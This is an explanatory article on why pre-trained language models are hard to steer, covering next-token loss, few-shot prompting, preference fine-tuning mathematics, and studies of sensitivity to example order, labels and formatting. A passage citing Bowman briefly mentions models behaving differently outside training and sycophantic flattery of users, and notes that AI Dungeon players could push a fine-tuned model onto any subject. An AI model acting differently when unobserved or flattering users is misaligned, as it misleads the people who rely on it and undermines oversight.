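# Why pre-trained language models are hard to steer, before and after fine-tuning

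## Pre-trained language models and what steering them means

A language model is a computer program, in practice a large neural network, that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build a modern one in two stages. In pre-training, they train the network only to predict how text continues, using a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is called a base model or pre-trained model. Post-training includes all later training and turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. Steering a model means moving its output towards a stated goal, through the wording of the input or through further training. Base models have a great deal of knowledge and skill, but users have found them hard to steer, in large part because of the pre-training objective.

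### Next-token prediction

A model handles text as tokens: words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens is then a product of these predictions:

$$p(x)=p(x_1)\;p(x_2\mid x_1)\;p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\cdots p(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})$$

Pre-training adjusts the network's weights to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, defines it as the average, over the training texts, of

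$$-\log p(x_1)-\log p(x_2\mid x_1)-\cdots-\log p(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})$$

At each position, the loss grows as the probability the model gave to the actual next token shrinks. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. It does not measure whether the text is true or what a user would like. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but certainly not to assert it in half of its answers. Yet if half of the relevant web pages assert it, the model minimises the loss by asserting it half the time.

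Because of the same objective, a base model given a request continues the document that the request appears to belong to. Lambert's textbook example is the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might go on to ask for the capital of Germany and then of Italy, because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, was given a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. Its continuation begins correctly with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, John McCain's Senate seat, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and terms of office in two sentences and stops. Both outputs contain the right answer, so the base model hardly lacks the knowledge to answer.

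GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, behaved the same way. According to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might lead it to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that the model was guessing at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage. Bowman (2023) writes in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that, without some adaptation, a language model will try to continue its instructions rather than follow them.

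### Zero-shot and few-shot prompting

The way around this is to write a text whose most natural continuation is the desired output. Bowman's example is the unfinished sentence "The translation of 'cat' in French is". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes the main types of prompting. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without giving worked examples, and a few-shot prompt adds some solved cases before the one the model has to complete.

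*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints their illustration. The zero-shot prompt is the line "Translate English to French:" with "cheese =>" below it. The few-shot prompt adds three solved lines between these, starting with "sea otter => loutre de mer". The model's weights are the same in both cases. In-context learning is the general name for a change in behaviour that comes only from material in the prompt.

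Examples helped GPT-3, though by varying amounts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training.

### Prompting as inference about the document

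Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued for recognition. To predict the next words of a document well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is. A prompt sets off the same process. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a possible continuation and $z$ the kind of document, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

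The first factor in each term is the probability of one kind of document given the prompt, and the second is the probability of the continuation in a document of that kind.

An invented example shows how much a base model's output can depend on the weights it gives to different kinds of document. Someone types in a request for a lentil soup recipe. The request might belong to a list of requests, a forum thread or a recipe page, and a recipe follows much more often in some of these than in others. The person then tries again with a heading above the request, like those on cookery sites. For simplicity, suppose the heading changes only the weights.

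| Kind of document | Chance that a recipe follows | Weight, request alone | Weight, with heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of requests | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Forum thread | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Recipe page | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Given the request alone, the chance of a recipe is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.19. Adding the heading raises it to about 0.69, though the model is equally able to write a recipe for lentil soup in both cases. The heading is evidence about the source of the text and contains no instruction. The spelling, the line breaks and everything else in the prompt are also evidence, whether or not the user meant anything by them. Reweighting the kinds of document cannot raise the chance above 0.9, which is the chance of a recipe in the most favourable kind.

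Xie and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea for a simplified setting in which each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves step by step between unseen states and emits a token at each one. A "concept", which corresponds to $z$, sets the probabilities of the moves. Their running example is the biography, which tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given the text "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model can infer the biography concept and produce "Polish". A few-shot prompt differs from the training documents because real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The theorem shows that the model's prediction still converges on the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps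 destroy.

They then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when the training text contained only one concept, when the text's token transitions were random, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text. In some settings, accuracy was higher with no examples than with a few. Accuracy also varied with the order of the examples, as other researchers had seen in GPT-3. Both results make sense if the model treats the prompt's format as evidence, which is sometimes misleading.

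The proof shows that in-context learning can arise in this way, but real text is not a mixture of hidden Markov models, and the theorem assumes a network that has fitted its training distribution exactly. Evidence from full-size models is mixed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fitted a version of the formula to post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the models' actual answer probabilities on held-out data. In this version, evidence adds up in log-odds, so one extra unit moves a probability of 1% to under 3%, but moves a probability of 50% to 73%. A small change to a prompt can therefore shift behaviour suddenly when the probability is near the middle of the range.

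However, *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on drawing expert knowledge out of language models, cites a finding that these models break a rule every Bayesian learner must follow when the order of the data carries no information. The rule is roughly that the learner's forecast must not drift, on average, when it takes in its own predictions as new data. The curves fitted by Bigelow and colleagues also suggest that the inference is not strictly Bayesian, since they discount later examples, whereas a strict Bayesian would count each independent example in full. Theorists still build on the Bayesian account. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), for example, attributes the limit on performance at inference time to uncertainty about which task the prompt poses. It seems safest to treat document inference as a good approximation that explains why prompts matter so much but does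 not predict which rewording will matter for a given model.

### Instruction tuning and preference fine-tuning

The other way to steer a model is to change its weights. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. They still use the next-token loss, but usually compute it only on the response, so that the model learns to produce responses rather than instructions. In terms of document inference, this training makes helpful exchanges by far the most likely kind of document.

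Writing a good response is slow, and judging which of two responses is better is often easier. Preference fine-tuning uses such comparisons. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made from GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example responses, and instruction-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses. The contractors then ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model responded to 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards responses with high predicted reward.

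The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. When GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to make it better at following instructions, the figure fell to 71%, so the prompt closed about 40% of the gap between 85% and an even 50%. The contractors even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. These results reflect the preferences of one group of paid raters, although a second group, whose judgements were not used in training, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

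OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. Its reason was that the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. That argument is weaker now because post-training takes a larger share of compute. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, used about 5% of its compute on post-training by Lambert's estimate, and the share has grown quickly since. The recipes of 2026 add long stages of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and some merge several specialist models into one. Lambert now thinks the "unlocking" view is likely to hold only for light post-training.

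The mathematics of preference fine-tuning shows how the starting model limits the result. A common assumption about the raters is that they prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with a probability that depends only on the difference between two hidden scores:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The reward model estimates $r$. It may look natural to maximise the expected reward and nothing else. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why this goes wrong: the best policy would then put all of its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and would do so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

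$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

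where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective. It becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Because the reward multiplies the old probability, the old probability never drops out. Suppose that the starting model gives a good response 2% of the time, that this response scores 2 points above every alternative, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The weight of the good response grows by a factor of $e^{4}$, about 54.6. That makes 0.02 × 54.6 = 1.09, against 0.98 for everything else, and the new probability is 1.09/2.07, or about 53%. Now let the good response start at one in ten thousand, with the same reward and the same $\beta$.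 It ends at about 0.5%. Developers can lower $\beta$ to push harder, at the cost of leaning more heavily on a reward model that is only an estimate. (The starting model is usually the instruction-tuned one, so the base model's influence comes at one remove.)

Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut through the same formula. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

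$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which is too expensive to compute. But the raters' choices depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. One can therefore train the language model directly on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)$$

where $\Delta_w$ is the amount by which training has so far raised the log-probability of the preferred response above its value under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\Delta_l$ is the same amount for the rejected one.

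This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

Actual training only approximates the ideal solution. Raters don't always agree with one another, and Korbak and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72% among the InstructGPT contractors. The explicit penalty may also do less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes experiments in which training with the penalty achieved no more true reward than training without it, when both moved the model the same distance from its starting point.

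### The problem as researchers put it in 2022 and 2023

The loss that makes base models hard to steer is also easy to predict. A developer can calculate in advance how far it will fall with more data, more compute and a larger network, but not what the model will be able to do or what it will output. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) called this combination paradoxical in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion model 8% of the time, and the 175-billion model 80% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day. Any single task is a tiny part of what the loss averages over, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly.

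They extended the point from abilities to control, writing that outputs are "difficult to predict or control" even when the model, the input and the topic stay fixed. One of their examples is *AI Dungeon*, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players could still get the model to discuss any subject.

The fourth of the eight things to know in Bowman's paper is the claim that no reliable techniques exist for steering language models. It covers prompting, fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning. In Bowman's view, all three produce useful systems, but none can guarantee appropriate behaviour in every situation a model is likely to meet. Bowman expected scale to both help and hinder control. Many control techniques work better on larger models because these models pick up the intended generalisation more readily. But larger models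 also become better at recognising the circumstances of their training, which makes them more likely to behave as expected there and differently elsewhere. Bowman's examples include sycophancy, in which a model's answers to subjective questions flatter the user's stated views.

The DPO paper (Rafailov et al.) opens by saying that large unsupervised language models learn broad knowledge and some reasoning, but that "achieving precise control of their behavior is difficult" because their training is wholly unsupervised. The paper uses this claim to motivate its method. Its experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, measure how well DPO learns from preferences and include prompted models only as baselines.

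All three statements are based on GPT-3, its contemporaries and the first months of GPT-4, and some of what they describe no longer happens. Modern tuned models keep to the question-and-answer format with "perfect consistency", in Lambert's words, so an assistant in 2026 will rarely respond to a question with a list of further questions. Whether these models can also be controlled precisely depends on what counts as control.

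### Three demands on control

At a minimum, a model should do the task the user asks for. For example, it should respond to a request for a recipe with a recipe. Benchmarks mostly measure whether the model does the task, usually with one fixed wording per question.

A user may also expect the model to be consistent, so that prompts with the same meaning work equally well. In the lentil soup example, success at 0.69 under one layout and 0.19 under another is inconsistent, even if the user happens to try the better layout first. Reporting an average over many prompts, or only the best prompt's result, can hide this inconsistency.

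The last demand is that the model change only what the user asked it to change. If someone asks for a more cheerful version of a text, the model should not also make it longer or simpler. Document inference gives a reason to expect such unrequested changes, or side effects. A heading that shifts the weight towards recipe pages also brings in their other typical features, such as units of measurement and chatty introductions. In theory, preference fine-tuning has fewer side effects, because under the formula for $\pi^*$, two responses with equal reward keep the same relative probability that they had before. But this prevents side effects only if the reward depends only on the intended property, and real rewards also depend on other properties. Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known problems of RLHF, so a model tuned for helpfulness may also become wordier.

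## GPT-3 and the order of examples in a prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that reordering the examples in a few-shot prompt could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best results then known. The order seldom means anything to the user, and a human reader would hardly notice the change, since the task and the examples stay the same.

### How far accuracy moved

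The models were three sizes of GPT-3 (2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters) and the older GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. Six of the tasks were classification, such as sorting news stories by topic. Another involved completing sentences like "Obama was born in" with facts, and the rest involved finding a detail in a text, such as the airline named in a travel request.

The best-known result comes from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews that the model must label Positive or Negative. Each prompt contains a few solved examples in the form "Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative" and ends with a new sentence and the word "Sentiment:". The researchers compare the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word and take the more probable word as the answer. They drew ten random sets of four examples and ran GPT-3 2.7B on all 24 possible orders of each set. Reordering alone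 could move accuracy from 54.3%, a little better than guessing, to 93.4%.

The order affected GPT-3's accuracy even when the prompt had only two examples. Accuracy was 88.5% when a Negative review of a Disney sequel came before a Positive review of an independent film, and 51.3% when the two were swapped.

More examples didn't reliably help, and the spread was still wide with 16. On DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, the average accuracy of GPT-3 2.7B fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Larger models were steadier only on some tasks. Given four examples, GPT-3 175B averaged 93.6% on the film reviews, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across five random sets. On CB, a test of whether a text supports, contradicts or leaves open a statement, it averaged 45.2%, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points. The five sets differed in content as well as order, so the standard deviations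 reflect both. Changes to the layout and wording around the examples also changed accuracy.

### Three biases

Zhao and colleagues traced the swings to three biases towards particular answers. One is majority label bias, a tendency to repeat answers that appear often in the prompt. In the fact test with four examples, GPT-3 2.7B repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. The same bias explains the drop on DBPedia, because a model given one example often repeats that example's label.

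Recency bias can make GPT-3 favour an answer near the end of the prompt even when most of the examples have a different answer. After three Positive examples followed by one Negative, GPT-3 2.7B labelled nearly 90% of the reviews Negative, though half of them were positive. In the fact test, the model repeated the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth example's 16.1 points too often.

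Common token bias is a model's tendency, acquired in pre-training, to favour words that were frequent in the pre-training data. DBPedia has the same number of texts on each topic, yet GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 topics, the correlation between a label's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

The first two biases are less strange if we think of the model as inferring what kind of document it is continuing. If the last few reviews on a web page are all negative, the page may well be a collection of negative reviews, in which case the next one is likely to be negative too. Such runs often help predict what comes next in the training data, even though the user ordered the examples in the prompt at random.

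Together, the biases mostly shift all of a prompt's answers in one direction. For one prompt that Zhao and colleagues examined, the usual threshold of 50% probability for answering "Positive" produced many false positives. Raising the threshold to 68% brought accuracy to 94%, because the model had already separated good reviews from bad ones quite well and only the threshold was wrong.

### Contextual calibration

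To correct for this bias, Zhao and colleagues adjust the model's output instead of the prompt, a method they call contextual calibration. They measure the bias with an input that has no content, then divide it out.

Take a prompt with two examples, "Subpar acting" labelled Negative and "Beautiful film" labelled Positive, and put "N/A" where the new review would go. Without bias, each label would get 50%. GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for Negative. For a real review, one divides each label's probability by its probability on "N/A" and picks the label with the larger result. If $p_c$ is the probability of label $c$ for the real review and $n_c$ its probability for "N/A", the corrected share is

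$$q_c=\frac{p_c/n_c}{\sum_k p_k/n_k}$$

The sum in the denominator only makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that an invented review scores 55% Positive:

| Step | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the review | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| First divided by second | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| Corrected share | 43% | 57% |

The answer changes from Positive to Negative. With two labels, the correction amounts to raising the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. It needs no additional training or labelled data.

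In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three contentless inputs, one of them an empty string. Average accuracy rose by as much as 30 points, and the spread usually shrank. These are the results for GPT-3 175B with four examples, in per cent, with standard deviations over the five sets:

| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
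| News topics (AGNews) | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| Entailment, three answers (CB) | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
| Entailment, two answers (RTE) | 58.7 ± 11.9 | 60.4 ± 8.1 |

In some cases the corrected 2.7-billion-parameter model beat the uncorrected 175-billion-parameter model, by up to 19.3 points. Some of the small model's apparent lack of ability was therefore due to bias.

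With two labels, the correction only moves the threshold between them. It never changes which of two reviews the model rates as more positive, so it can't help if the model ranks reviews badly under a given prompt. It also assumes that the labels should get equal scores when the input has no content, and the measured bias depends on which contentless input is used. With one film-review example in the prompt, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.4% when that input was "the man." but only to 69.1% when it was "the".

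Open-ended text is even harder to calibrate. When the answer was a short phrase, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the probabilities for the first token, because that token nearly determined the rest. A letter or a story has no fixed list of answers whose probabilities can be evened out, and its first token determines very little of what follows. They left this case to future work. They also wrote that, even for classification, calibration reduces the need to tune prompts but does not remove it.

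### Good orders for one model are not good for another

An order of examples that works well for one model may work badly for another. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran all 24 orders of four film-review examples through several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. They also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for GPT-3 2.7B and for GPT-3 175B. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.05, so an order's rank on one model was almost no guide to its rank on the other.

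No pattern of labels, such as alternating positive and negative examples, did well across models either. This is some evidence against recency bias as a full explanation, because if it were one, prompts that end in a run of the same label should do worse in every model. Most of the bad orders did produce lopsided predictions, which is consistent with the biases. But when Lu and colleagues applied contextual calibration to GPT-2 prompts with two examples, accuracy rose and still varied widely between prompts.

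Their remedy was to choose a good order without labelled test data. They had the model generate sample inputs, ran every candidate order on these, and kept the orders whose predicted labels were most evenly spread. The search has to be repeated for each new model. Averaged over eleven tasks, the method improved accuracy by 13% in relative terms, with the largest gains where order mattered most. On the film reviews, the largest GPT-2 went from 66.8% to 81.8%, while GPT-3 175B stayed at 93.9%.

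### What the examples teach

If the order of correct examples can do so much damage, wrong labels might be expected to ruin a prompt. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that they often hardly matter. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3 175B, with 16 examples per prompt. They then replaced every example's label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points, on average 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. (They speak of 12 models because they used each of the six in two ways: to predict the label from the input, or to find the label that makes the input most probable.)

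Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered the scores of most tested models by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels took off 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. The examples helped little or not at all when the prompt left out either the inputs or the labels and so no longer showed pairs.

Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly convey the type of text, the possible answers and the layout. The link between a favourable review and the word "positive" comes from pre-training. This fits the account of Xie and colleagues, in which a prompt helps the model recognise a task it has already learned. Min and colleagues pointed out that few-shot prompting may therefore fail on tasks whose rule the model has not already learned. Audio models have since shown a similar pattern. In *When Demonstrations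 Fail* (2026), shuffling the labels of the example clips did not affect how often the models kept to the required answer format.

### When the labels do matter

The finding soon drew replies. One problem is that random labels are sometimes correct. With two possible labels, about half are correct by chance, so the prompt still contains some evidence for the true rule and no consistent evidence for another. A second problem is that averaging can hide large losses in individual cases. Min and colleagues themselves noted a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial sentences.

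*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) tested both points on 17 classification datasets. With GPT-J, an open model of 6 billion parameters, the gap between results with entirely correct and entirely wrong labels reached about 80 points on a hate-speech dataset. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. This effect ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 points across datasets, and it was small mainly where the model could barely do the task even with correct labels. Labels make little difference when a model is close to guessing anyway, so including such tasks lowers the average.

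Model size also affects how models respond to the examples in a prompt. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that adopts the reversed rule should fall well below 50%, and one that relies on the usual meaning of the words should stay above it. The GPT-3 base models fell only to about chance. Text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model that had also received instruction training, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. OpenAI had not published that model's size, but Google's PaLM models, which differ only in size, showed the same trend, with accuracy as low as 31%.

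Larger models also lost little performance when the labels were "foo" and "bar", while small models lost much more. These labels have no prior link to the task, so a model can learn what they mean only from the examples.

The size at which this ability appears varies. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models of just over a billion parameters learned reversed answers in some tasks, but *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), on sentiment and entailment, is subtitled "Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels". The tasks may explain the difference, since a model has to overcome a stronger existing meaning for a word like "positive" than for an arbitrary answer option. Adding more examples does not fully remove the old associations either. According to *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), the open models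 LLaMA and Falcon usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones, even with as many examples as would fit in the prompt.

On balance, the replies narrow the original claim but don't overturn it. When the labels in the examples follow no rule, the model falls back on its pre-training, often with good results. It can learn a new rule from examples that follow it consistently, but the existing meanings of the label words interfere with learning it.

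### Instructions beside the examples

Many prompts also describe the task in words. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested how much this description contributes. They wrote more than 30 templates for their main task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates contained the right question ("Can we infer that...?"). Others contained a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news, or an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes.

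Given 16 examples, GPT-3 175B did about equally well with proper, misleading and irrelevant templates. It did worse only when no text separated the two sentences. The other models learned from examples by updating their weights, so their results are less direct evidence about prompting. They also did as well with irrelevant templates as with proper ones, but each did worse with at least one kind of misleading template.

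Without any examples, GPT-3 was barely better than chance, so the templates could make little difference. T0++, which was instruction-tuned on many tasks, did have different average scores for different kinds of template. Yet it scored 78% when asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper questions. It would have scored 52.7% if it had been judging grammar. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model is following the instruction in the prompt.

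A similar gap appears in tuned models that researchers still use. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that sort political texts with a codebook, a list of categories and their definitions. The researchers moved each definition to a different category name. For example, "march" might be given the definition of a rally. On news reports of protests, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model followed the new definitions in 10.75% of cases and kept to the original labels in 55.80%. On two other datasets, it followed the new definitions in 12.87% and 3.24% of cases.

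Relabeling the worked examples to match the new definitions, without changing their texts, made the models follow those definitions far more often. A few examples that apply an unusual definition are therefore likely to be more effective at getting a model to use it than the definition alone.

### Long prompts and newer models

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 used early models, mostly with 16 or fewer examples in the prompt. Later models accept far longer prompts. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) gave models of about 7 billion parameters up to 2,000 examples. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of one version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 points across five classification datasets. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling 10.

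That holds for random shuffles. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped the examples by label, as they might be in a sorted spreadsheet, the harm grew with the length of the prompt. On a dataset with 151 labels, grouping 1,169 examples lowered the score of another version of Llama 2 by 25.7 points. The model is still sensitive to order when the prompt has many examples, but a random shuffle is unlikely to produce a bad order.

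Order affects reasoning tasks differently from classification. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five random orders of examples with full worked solutions, mainly to mathematics problems. The spread in accuracy between orders grew with the number of examples, up to 128, both in ordinary models and in models trained to reason at length before answering. More examples did improve the reasoning models overall. For example, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.18% with 16 examples to 73.07% with 128. Arranging the solutions so that each led smoothly to the next raised accuracy by up to 5.42 points on one mathematics task. This may be because the model learns a procedure from the sequence and learns it less well when the order is poor, which is the explanation Chung and colleagues favour.

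With shorter prompts, the effect of order has become much smaller, at least for typical orders. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, with 8 to 28 examples. Reordering the examples produced a standard deviation in accuracy of about 2.0 points, compared with about 2.3 points for changing the examples. For GPT-5 nano, reordering had a slightly larger effect than changing the examples (2.3 points against 2.0). The best order for one set of mathematics problems still did no better than an average order on another. A typical change of 2 points is a nuisance, but it no longer decides whether the model can do the task. The largest closed models were not tested and may behave differently.

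Other recent work also shows that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), larger models were less sensitive to the prompt, chat models were less sensitive than their base models, and adding the first example sharply reduced sensitivity. *SMMILE* (2025), a test of medical models that take both images and text, still found recency bias. Label words can also cause trouble in newer designs such as diffusion language models, which fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. When the sentiment labels were "circle" and "square", all five designs in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) gave answers that no longer depended on the input.

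Strong models also need examples less often. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked solutions rarely made them more accurate than a prompt without examples did, and mainly set the format of the answer. Examples still help when they have to define the task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), closed models had to infer positions in a network of fruit names and answer without reasoning first. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples, and Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus also gained substantially from examples.

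## Formatting changes and the dispute over how much they matter

A prompt's layout, such as its colons, capital letters and line breaks, usually matters little to a human reader, as does the order of its examples. But in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing only the layout could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Other researchers have since argued that much of this variation comes from how researchers score the answers.

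### FormatSpread

Their tool, FormatSpread, breaks a prompt format into fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A string such as a line break joins the fields, and lists of answer options also have a numbering style. FormatSpread makes new formats by replacing the separators, joining strings, capitalisation and numbering with common alternatives. It keeps the fields, their order and the descriptors' wording, so all the formats it generates from one original should mean the same thing.

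The table shows one of the smallest possible formatting changes. The task is to identify whether a short passage contains a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. The passage is invented, and a full prompt would also include an instruction and worked examples. Sclar and colleagues reported the accuracies shown for the two formats.

| | With colons | Without colons |
|---|---|---|
| First line | `passage:The plumber never turns up on time.` | `passage The plumber never turns up on time.` |
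| Second line | `answer:` | `answer` |
| Accuracy, ranking the allowed answers | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, matching the generated text | 61.2% | 33.2% |

Ranking takes the most probable of the four allowed answers, as in the film-review experiments with GPT-3. For matching, the model writes text and the researchers check whether it begins with the correct answer. Removing the colons raises accuracy by 78 points under ranking and lowers it by 28 points under matching, so even the direction of the effect can depend on the scoring method. The accuracy of 4.3% is far below the 25% that guessing would give, which suggests a strong bias towards wrong labels, like the biases that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

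The spread of a task is the gap between the best and the worst format. If $a(p_i)$ is the accuracy under format $p_i$, then

$$\text{spread}=\max_i a(p_i)-\min_i a(p_i)$$

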